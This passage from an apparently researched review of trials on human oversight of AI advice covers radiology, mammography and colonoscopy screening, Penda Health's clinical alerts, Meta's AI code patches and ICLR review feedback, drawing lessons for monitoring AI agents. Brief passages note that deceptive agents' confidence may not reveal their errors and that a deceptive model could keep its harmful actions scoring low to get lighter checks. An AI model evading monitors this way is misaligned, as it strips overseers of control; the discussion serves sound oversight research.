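Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds of disease. The AI's evidence is the log-odds of its prediction minus the log-odds of disease among patients in general. An ideal reader would give both terms a weight of 1 and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that they had not already taken from the X-ray.

Suppose a condition affects 15% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 50% probability of disease, while the algorithm predicts 30%. If the algorithm usually gives much higher figures for X-rays with such a shadow, the radiologist has reason to lower the estimate. But 30% is also twice the 15% base rate, so a radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence will raise the estimate instead, to 71% if they give the prediction full weight or to 56% if they give it a weight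 of 0.26.

In such cases, giving the AI too little weight limits the harm from double-counting, so training that only persuaded radiologists to trust the AI more would make their assessments worse.

The researchers estimate that double-counting points radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the radiologists' estimates did move further from the specialists' opinion when they saw predictions. The researchers had not registered this modelling in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the finding of no average gain. People overseeing AI could easily make the same mistake. Someone who reads an agent's log and then a monitor's warning based on the same log may take the warning as confirmation when it only repeats what they have already taken into account.

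Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. They calculated the best arrangement for each case from the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. Even if a missed diagnosis is assumed to be extremely harmful, their policy involves a radiologist in only about half of the cases, and mostly without the AI's prediction. If training could get radiologists to combine the information correctly, the policy would have them work with the AI's prediction far more often.

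In Bono's arrangement at Microsoft, the agent's verdict decides who handles an email, and the analyst sees that verdict. The radiology policy would instead route emails by the agent's confidence. Analysts would get the uncertain ones, including those the agent had cleared, mostly without seeing its opinion. This works only if the AI's confidence shows which cases it may have got wrong. Confidence did not show this on the deception transcripts that Xu and colleagues tested, so an overseer looking for deceptive agents could not yet rely on this policy.

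### Physicians given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects doctors against a chatbot's mistakes. All 44 physicians, who were in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional access to recommendations from GPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

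Physicians with the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with the original ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, these physicians were right in about 62% of those, a fall of nearly 29 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

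The trial shows that even doctors who have learned to be wary of AI advice do worse when it is wrong than when it is right. But all the doctors worked with AI, so part of the difference is the benefit the comparison group got from correct advice, not harm from the errors. They all took the course too, so the trial cannot show whether it reduced that harm.

An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), did include an unassisted group. The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the trial's 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with a language model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, and that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unassisted physicians. These scores are not directly comparable with those from Pakistan, but they suggest that access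 to a good model does not guarantee much benefit. If the Pakistani physicians also gained little from the original advice, most of their 14-point adjusted difference would be harm compared with having no AI. If the original advice had instead raised their scores a lot, the flawed version might have left them no worse off than having no AI.

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues had a more dramatic result. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 prepared mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they misjudged most of the mammograms with wrong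 suggestions, either by following the suggestion or by making some other mistake. This experiment, too, doesn't show how often the radiologists would have been wrong about those 12 mammograms unaided.

AI assistance can also be linked to worse detection of errors that were not planted. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared ways of checking whether published social science could be reproduced. AI assistance brought no measurable advantage, and AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors than human-only teams.

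### Recruiters with better and worse tools

One explanation for such results is that people stop trying once the AI seems good enough. Dell'Acqua models this idea in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A worker can accept the AI's recommendation without effort or work out the right answer themselves, which they do only when they have enough doubt about the recommendation. Workers have less doubt when the AI is more accurate, so they check less often, and the combined result can get worse even though the AI has improved.

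To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, and told recruiters to judge candidates on that ability alone, which gave him a ground truth. One group worked without AI. The other groups had an AI tool that was right almost every time, about 85% of the time or about 75% of the time, depending on the group, and the instructions stated its accuracy. Recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback before the 32 that counted.

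| Tool | Tool alone | Recruiters with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Worse tool | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better tool | 85% | 74.4% |
| Near-perfect tool | over 99% | 84.8% |

Dell'Acqua's main claim is that recruiters did better with the worse tool than with the better one. Accuracy differed by only one point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The claim depends on a second score, which gives more credit for confident correct answers and larger penalties for confident mistakes. On that score, recruiters with the worse tool led by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

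The evidence on effort is stronger. Recruiters spent about 30 seconds on each application with the worse tool, compared with about 19 seconds with the better tool and 20 with no tool. But Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the instructions differed in more than the stated accuracy. They described the better tool as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as performing "well" and making "some". This wording could have influenced how hard people worked. If so, a company could encourage more effort by describing the better tool less favorably, without switching to the worse one.

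Collins also notes that recruiters with the better tool were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had followed every recommendation. Recruiters with the near-perfect tool lost about 15 points by disagreeing with it, even though Dell'Acqua had told them it was right more than 99% of the time. Both groups overruled their tools too often, which is under-reliance, the opposite of what the paper's title suggests.

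The model's prediction depends on workers finding the right answer when they make an effort. Recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time, so staying alert could not help them much. A software engineer who can test an agent's code is closer to the worker in the model. A tool that discourages such overseers from checking could do real damage, though Dell'Acqua's experiment does not show how much.

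### Grades with an AI's name on them

Overseers may also judge the same work differently when they believe an AI produced it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and entered the grade they thought it deserved. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to a colleague or to an AI grading system. They also varied the student's work so that the fair grade was either 8, making the proposed grade too harsh, or 2, making it too lenient.

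Teachers had a list beside the exercise showing which of the five answers were correct, so they only had to count the correct ones. They still fell well short of correcting the three-point error.

| Proposed grade | Average distance from the fair grade, labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
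| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers left more of the harsh error in place when they thought it came from an AI. The label had no clear effect on lenient errors, although the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A combined analysis did find a significant difference between the two scenarios.

The label had a much smaller effect than the proposed grade. Even when the harsh grade was attributed to a colleague, the average teacher's final grade was 1.4 points away from the correct one, which could be found by counting to five. If this held for people overseeing AI, removing the AI's name from its work would help less than having them judge the work before seeing any proposed verdict.

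Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect on harsh grades to teachers' belief in the AI's competence, but this explanation is weak because the teachers gave their opinion of the grader only after choosing a grade. The paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with deference to a competent machine. The label's effect was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology. The differences between these groups and others are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who know technology well make tougher overseers.

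This is the most direct evidence here about people in the overseer's position, because it measures how they treat an AI's finished work. But they had no assistance, so it doesn't show whether a second tool would help them find the mistake.

### Errors placed by hand

In some of these trials, the researchers controlled where the AI was wrong, which saves a lot of work. The real agent made no mistakes on Bono's 93 emails, but by controlling the errors he collected 56 decisions in which an assisted analyst judged a wrongly cleared email. To find 56 such misses in live work with an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails, researchers would have to check roughly 2,400 reported emails, including those everyone had accepted as harmless.

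Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Bono's control group caught the emails he had made the agent miss about as often as the other malicious emails, so they were no harder than average. If the emails a real agent misses are also harder for people, the 54% that assisted analysts caught is too optimistic. Agarwal and Dell'Acqua used real algorithms, which made real errors, but they couldn't control which cases the AI got wrong.

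The lack of real consequences may matter less than critics assume. The radiologists that Agarwal and colleagues recruited were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for patient care. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. Dell'Acqua told recruiters that the applicants were real candidates for a client, and the recruiters still overruled a tool that was nearly always right. These results don't show that people rely on AI in the same way when a mistake could harm a patient or a company. The hospital radiologists may have worked without AI predictions, and no one in these trials had to explain afterwards why they had followed or overruled the AI.

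Workload is harder to reproduce. Bono's analysts sorted 25 emails in under an hour with nothing else to do, while a large company may receive thousands of reports a week. The radiologists had no time limit and no treating physician waiting for an answer. Saving reading time is a large part of the reason for using AI in live mammography screening. A trial without workload pressure can therefore miss both the main benefit of a tool and the main temptation to use it carelessly.

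Most of these trials were too short for participants to form habits. Bono gave analysts the agent's accuracy as two percentages because they had no time to learn it from experience. On the job, they would have to judge it from experience, often without finding out which of their decisions had been wrong.

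## Randomized trials in live clinical work

The most developed evidence from field trials comes from medicine, above all from cancer screening, though it is only indirect evidence about oversight of AI. Screening suits such trials because radiologists do the same detection task thousands of times a year, biopsies check the cancers they suspect, and symptoms later reveal many of those they missed. Medical researchers also traditionally register trials publicly and name the main outcome in a protocol, which makes it harder to pick the most flattering result afterwards.

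### Mammograms with one reader or two

In traditional breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI, the Swedish trial mentioned earlier, tested a procedure in which AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

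Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results of their trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They randomly assigned 105,934 women and excluded 19 from the analysis.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
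| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the figures for cancers found at screening come from an expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

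AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, ecancer reports, roughly what one would expect if nearly nine in ten mammograms went to a single reader. That figure comes from an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that AI-supported reading had by then found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, so detection had at least not fallen.

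MASAI tested a whole workflow. The software changed both how many people read each mammogram and what they saw, and no group of women had two readers with the marks or one reader without them. The marks may have raised detection by more than the net gain, with the loss of the second reader offsetting part of that increase. Or the radiologists may have read better because they had fewer mammograms to read. A screening programme can decide whether to switch without knowing which explanation is right. But the result does not mean that adding flags to unchanged work would raise detection by seven points. The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues came closer to testing that, and it found no average gain from predictions.

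### Why interval cancers matter more than detections

A screening tool can find more cancers without helping patients. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and finding them leads to needless treatment, a problem known as overdiagnosis. Biopsies still confirm them as cancers, so they count as successes for the tool. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, are harder to dismiss as harmless. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that they make up about 30% of cancers in screened women, tend to be aggressive and have a relatively poor prognosis. If better screening catches dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

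In MASAI, the published rates imply 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference of 11, and about 75 more cancers found at screening with AI support. Because the women were assigned at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with. Most of the extra detections must therefore be cancers that would have come to light at a later screening, or never. They count as successes in the detection rate either way. With 82 interval cancers but only as many detections as the control group, the AI-supported group would have had a detection rate of about 76%, so most of the rise to 80.5% comes from the extra detections.

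The expert panel argues that finding these cancers was a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That makes widespread overdiagnosis less likely, though small invasive cancers can also be slow-growing. Later screening rounds could help settle the question, because if the AI found cancers early, fewer should remain to be found in the AI-supported group.

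The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. MASAI was designed to test whether AI-supported reading would increase interval cancers by 20% or more, and the upper limit of 18% only just rules that out. The trial therefore shows that radiologists could do a little over half the reading without a large increase in dangerous misses. It was too small to show that misses fell, as Gommers and colleagues acknowledge in a quote in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), although ecancer's report presents the 12% as an established effect. A trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction. The interval cancers in the AI-supported group did look less threatening, with 75 invasive ones against 89 and 38 large or advanced tumours against 48.

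Better software may not reduce interval cancers much either. In the study that compared versions of the MASAI software, the share of screen-detected cancers given the top score of 10 rose from 87.1% with the version MASAI used to 93.5% with a newer one. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. The newer version had improved on the cancers that radiologists were already finding, like the version that "improved on easy cancers" in the worked example by Strigini and colleagues. Some interval cancers don't show on a mammogram at all, so no version could flag every one.

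### Boxes around polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software analyses the video as it comes in and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. This setup comes much closer than MASAI's to adding a flag and leaving the rest of the work unchanged.

Most trials report the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This differs from a detection rate as used so far because it is a share of all patients, not only those who have adenomas. According to the review *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues (2024) pooled 44 randomized trials and found that the software raised the rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. In some of the trials, doctors examined each patient twice in a row to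 find adenomas missed the first time. In those trials, the share of adenomas missed fell from 35.3% to 16.1% with the software.

A newer analysis, *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026), covers 48 trials of 16 systems with 38,986 patients. In 42 of those trials, doctors found adenomas in a larger share of patients with the software than without it.

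Results from ordinary practice have been less impressive. *Computer-aided Detection of Polyps Does Not Improve Colonoscopist Performance* (Ladabaum, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) describes the use of GI Genius, a widely used system, in one Stanford outpatient unit for three months. Doctors used it in 97% of eligible colonoscopies and found adenomas in 40.1% of patients, compared with 41.8% before. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Falls Short in Real-World Practice* reports that pooled nonrandomized studies of routine use also showed no improvement.

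Randomized trials in everyday settings have had mixed results. In the British COLO-DETECT trial, AI assistance raised the detection rate from 48% to 57%, according to MDedge's *AI-Aided Colonoscopy’s ‘Intelligent’ Module Ups Polyp Detection*. In *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, experienced doctors at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada reached 38.4% with a different system and 37.7% without it. A trial with 914 patients in German private practices found no significant gain either, according to ReachMD.

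### Explaining the gap between trials and practice

The randomized trials may overstate the software's benefit. Doctors can see whether its boxes are on the screen, and Ladabaum and colleagues note that those in the trials also knew the hypothesis. They may have inspected the bowel more carefully when the software was on. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, add that the trial doctors were often authors on the resulting papers.

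The opposite may happen in routine use. A doctor who trusts the software to catch polyps may expose less of the bowel wall to the camera, and the software can't flag polyps outside the camera's view. Doctors may also dismiss correct boxes, or ignore a suspicious spot because no box appeared. When Watkins and colleagues surveyed the Stanford doctors, more than 80% were enthusiastic about AI in colonoscopy, so hostility to the tool does not explain the result. Only 2 of 21 thought it had found a meaningful number of polyps that they had missed. Doctors with high detection rates were more likely than others to suspect that colleagues had relaxed, but the doctors did not generally agree on any one explanation.

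Another possibility is that the Stanford study was too small to detect a benefit. After the researchers adjusted for trends at other sites, the estimated effect was an odds ratio of 1.14, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.56. Shinozaki and colleagues found that GI Genius raised the adenoma detection rate by a relative 15% in randomized trials. Starting from Stanford's 41.8%, that would be an odds ratio of about 1.29, which is well inside the interval, so the study's title overstates its findings.

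A much larger study has since tested the same system in routine practice, this time with randomization. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) analysed about 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration, which randomly chose which facilities would receive the software first.

| | Before | After |
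|---|---|---|
| 42 facilities with the software | 50.7% | 54.9% |
| 97 facilities without it | 51.8% | 51.1% |

The net gain of 4.9 points is a rise of about 10%, somewhat less than the 15% in the pooled trials of the same system. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that doctors at every skill level improved, including some who had been finding adenomas in over 65% of patients. This suggests that the software can help even good doctors. Most plausibly, the benefit is real but smaller in routine use, and studies with a few hundred patients will often miss it. Doctors may also be more careful because they know the boxes are on, but a hospital that installs the software would get that benefit too.

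### Surrogate and final outcomes

The adenoma detection rate is a surrogate for cancer, the outcome patients care about, and is used because cancers are rare and take years to develop. The case for using it is that doctors who find adenomas in more patients have fewer patients who later develop cancer. Shinozaki and colleagues cite an estimate that each extra percentage point in the detection rate is associated with 3% fewer interval cancers. If that held for gains from software, the 4.9-point gain in the veterans' study would mean about 14% fewer interval cancers.

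The estimate may not hold when software raises the detection rate. It comes from comparing doctors, and a doctor who finds many adenomas is probably thorough in other ways, including with dangerous growths that are hard to see. Software could raise the same rate by pointing out tiny adenomas that would seldom have become cancer. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a Taiwanese trial with 1,356 participants by Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), adenoma detection rose significantly in only one subgroup. That rise came mainly from the tiniest adenomas and led to more frequent follow-up examinations. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that in the trials Soleymanjahi and colleagues pooled, the share of patients with an advanced growth rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. It adds that current guidance neither recommends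 nor rejects routine use of the software. Dominitz and colleagues found no effect on other kinds of lesion and had no data on polyp size.

One large US analysis of health records did look at cancers, and found that interval colorectal cancer was nearly half as common with AI-assisted colonoscopy as under earlier practice, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026). The software was not assigned at random, however. The reduction is also several times what the veterans' gain would predict, which suggests that other things had changed as well.

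An AI assistant for code reviewers could fail in the same way. If it doubled the number of faults that reviewers report by pointing out minor ones, it would appear successful in a trial that counted faults, even if reviewers still missed every serious vulnerability.

### A language model that checks clinicians' decisions

The closest clinical parallel to an oversight assistant is AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. When an officer finishes a section of the patient's record, GPT-4o reviews it and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow is an advisory the officer can open or ignore, and red is a pop-up the officer must acknowledge but need not act on.

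Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool's introduction in 15 clinics over almost 40,000 visits. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to receive it. After some clinicians left, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. A panel of 108 physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Over the main seven weeks, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

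The published figures imply that raters saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so failures were far more common than in most oversight work. The ground truth was also unreliable, because two physicians rating the same visit agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance (Fleiss' kappa between 0.22 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement).

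A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the written record, and the tool prompted clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the notes rather than the care, especially for history-taking, where errors fell most (by 32%). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

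Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was a poor measure of quality. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those who had received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

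### Getting clinicians to heed the alerts

Penda's first version of the tool gave advice only on request, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The version in the study ran automatically, but that alone did not make clinicians act on its advice. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. It could do this for both groups because the tool also ran silently for clinicians who didn't have it, recording the alerts they would have seen. In the first month, the share was 35–40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made little difference at first.

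Penda's managers thought most red alerts were sound and tried to get clinicians to follow them. Respected colleagues coached the others, and each clinician learned how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The share of red alerts left unresolved fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The tool reduced treatment errors by 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also fixed slow responses and adjusted the alerts during that month. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved improved at first and then slipped back. Heeding alerts also took time, and the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

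*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a later, more rigorous trial by a largely separate team. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses. Independent physicians judged each case without knowing the clinician's group.

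| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result probably changed direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the tool's group and 24 to the control group, and another contributed 90 and 585. The first study avoided much of this imbalance by randomizing within each clinic.

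Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate that studying hospitalizations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. In a report by Michigan Public (2026), a clinical officer at Penda credits the tool with the discovery of an infant's heart defect. If the tool prevents harm mainly in rare cases like that, a trial of this size would be unlikely to detect the benefit.

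As in the first study, experts who read the records rated diagnoses and treatment plans more highly with the tool. But specific checks on care, such as whether children with malnutrition received a diagnosis or patients with fever received the right antibiotics, showed no clear improvement. These checks involved far fewer patients, so they don't contradict the ratings, but it remains possible that the notes improved more than the care.

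The researchers also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. Experts judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 20%, partly followed 57% and did not follow 23%, and in 72% of cases the experts thought the clinician's response was not clinically justified. Clinicians under-relied on the alerts, and the trial added no incentives to follow them. The comparison may also understate the tool's effect. The trial began four days after the first study ended, so some control clinicians had probably used the tool until that week and could still apply what they had learned from it.

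### What carries over to overseeing AI

Penda's experience with ignored alerts probably transfers to the oversight of AI agents, and the problem may be worse there, because overseers would usually face rarer failures and therefore a much larger share of false flags than 8%. On the other hand, Penda's alerts criticized the clinicians' own decisions, and people may find it easier to accept that an agent made a mistake than that they did.

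Running the tool silently for the control group would work equally well in a trial of an agent monitor. Researchers could see which failures the tool would have flagged for unassisted overseers, then compare the two groups' catch rates separately for flagged and unflagged failures. But at Penda, one patient in the control group, a young adult with chest pain, died after the tool had logged several red alerts that the clinician could not see. A company that recorded warnings about a dangerous agent without showing them to overseers would need a rule for when to step in.

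The equivalent of an interval cancer in oversight work is a failure that surfaces after an overseer has approved the work, such as a security breach that investigators trace to an accepted code change. Counting these failures would guard against favouring tools that mainly find trivial problems. But the count could miss well-hidden backdoors, which may never be found, whereas a dangerous tumour that screening misses is usually found within a few years.

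MASAI's division of labour is the least safe part of its design to transfer to other oversight work. A single reader was enough for low-scoring mammograms because most cancers scored high, and tumours do not adapt to the screening. If an attacker or a deceptive model learned to make its harmful actions score 10 no more often than ordinary ones, about nine in ten of those harmful actions would get the lighter check, and a trial with only ordinary failures would not reveal this.

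The length of such trials is another obstacle. The first women entered MASAI in April 2021 and the final results appeared in January 2026, by which point a newer version of the software existed. The results are still useful to a screening programme because mammograms had changed little, whereas an AI agent and its monitor would both have been replaced several times in that period.

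## Randomized trials in live code review, peer review and courts

Researchers have also run large randomized trials in code review, peer review and bail hearings, but these trials had much less ground truth than the medical ones.

### Who checks the AI's patch?

At Meta, a colleague must review each engineer's code changes. The reviewer leaves comments, and the engineer revises the code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that reads a reviewer's comment and writes a patch, a small edit meant to address it. The engineer can accept the patch with a click.

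Meta ran two randomized trials in late 2024 to check that the tool did not slow reviews down. Both compared reviews with GPT-4o patches to reviews without AI patches. Meta showed reviewers the full patches in the first trial and collapsed them in the second, though reviewers could still open them.

| Change compared with no AI patches | Patches visible to reviewers | Patches collapsed for reviewers |
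|---|---|---|
| Time reviewers spent looking at the code | +6.7% (p < 0.001) | +1.2% (p = 0.66) |
| Time the code spent in review, including waiting | +5.5% (p = 0.03) | +0.4% (p = 0.86) |
| Time from publishing the change to closing it | +3.0% (p = 0.10) | +0.3% (p = 0.67) |

The tool was meant to save authors work, but it added work for reviewers. Engineers told the researchers they felt they had to check any AI patch before approving a change. Reviews took longer when more patches were on the screen, even if the reviewer neither accepted nor rejected them.

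Collapsing the patches probably solved the problem, though the second trial is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Its p-values imply a 95% interval of about −4% to +7% for the change in reviewers' active time, which just includes the slowdown in the first trial.

Meta treated the extra time as a fault in the design, but it is less clearly a fault from an oversight perspective, because a reviewer who checks an AI's patch is overseeing an AI. This also makes the result more direct evidence about AI oversight than most of the medical trials provide. Whether the checking was worth 6.7% more of reviewers' time depends on how many bad patches they caught, which neither trial measured. Code authors applied patches for 10.7% of the comments that called for a code change in the first trial and 10.5% in the second, so the reviewers' scrutiny had little visible effect on how many patches went into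 the code, though it may have affected which ones did.

As a further safeguard, the tool showed the author a patch that no reviewer had approved only if it passed automated tests and other checks. An accepted patch also became part of a new version of the change, where the reviewer could see it again. The faults most likely to get through would be those that tests miss, like the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

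Maddila and colleagues argue that fixing the code is the author's job and that experienced reviewers already have too much to do. They contrast their design with a similar tool at Google, which shows AI fixes to reviewers for approval before authors see them. Google has published how often reviewers approve these fixes but not how much time reviewers spend on them.

Meta later introduced two better models, releasing each to all its engineers at once so that nobody had to wait for the improvement. Code authors applied patches for 16.1% of the relevant comments after the first release and 19.8% after the second. Review times did not appear to get worse, but Meta no longer had a control group to compare them with.

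### Measuring defects instead of minutes

Review software records time automatically, but someone has to find missed defects before they can be counted. Even studies that give reviewers an AI assistant may not try to count them. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, report what they call a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. Ten developers each reviewed two code changes, one with an AI review provided at the start and one with an assistant that answered questions on request. Most preferred the review at the start, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. But everyone had AI help, and the results come from interviews and observation, so the study can't show whether either version helped people find defects.

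Aðalsteinsson and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment by Tufano and colleagues that did use code with deliberately inserted faults. Based on it, they warn that automatically highlighted lines can lead reviewers to miss problems elsewhere. The highlights might therefore lower b, the catch rate on failures that the tool does not flag. Time logs would not show this. A reviewer who looked only at the highlighted lines might finish sooner, which would count as a success in a trial like Meta's.

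### AI feedback on 20,000 peer reviews

A much larger trial took place at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), an AI conference that received 11,603 papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tool that comments on reviewers' drafts. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026, but the figures here come from the 2025 preprint. The evidence is indirect because the reviewers were judging research by people.

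Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs could see the suggestions, and the reviewer was free to ignore them.

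The researchers selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 as controls. They posted feedback on 18,946 of the selected reviews. Most of the others needed none, according to the system, and some feedback failed automated quality tests. Of the reviewers who got feedback, 26.6% revised their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group. This comparison slightly favours the tool because it excludes selected reviews that got no feedback. Even if none of those reviewers had revised their review, the rate among all selected reviews would still have been 22.4%.

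The effect on the reviews was small on average, because nearly three-quarters of the reviews that received feedback did not change. Reviews selected for feedback grew by 14 more words than control reviews. Authors wrote 6% longer replies to the selected reviews, and the reviewers' answers to those replies were 5.5% longer.

Two AI researchers read the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a summary by Zou and Thakkar for the conference's blog, describes this as feedback improving quality in 89% of cases. But Thakkar and colleagues had picked the 100 from reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The comparison also left out reviews that people in the control group had revised on their own, which might have improved too. It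 shows that reviewers who followed the advice usually ended up with a better review, but it doesn't measure how much the tool improved the average review.

Papers with at least one selected review had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, against 30.8% for papers with none. The difference was not statistically significant, with a rough 95% interval from slightly below zero to about 3 percentage points. Acceptance is also a poor substitute for ground truth. Thakkar and colleagues cite an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS 2014, in which two committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers.

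### A better review may find no more errors

Every quality measure in the ICLR trial could improve without reviewers finding more errors. The researchers designed the tool to improve existing comments and not to suggest new points, so it could not help when a reviewer overlooked a mistake in a proof. It could correct reviewers who had misread a paper, but it rarely did, because it had to be certain of the mistake and support the correction with a quotation.

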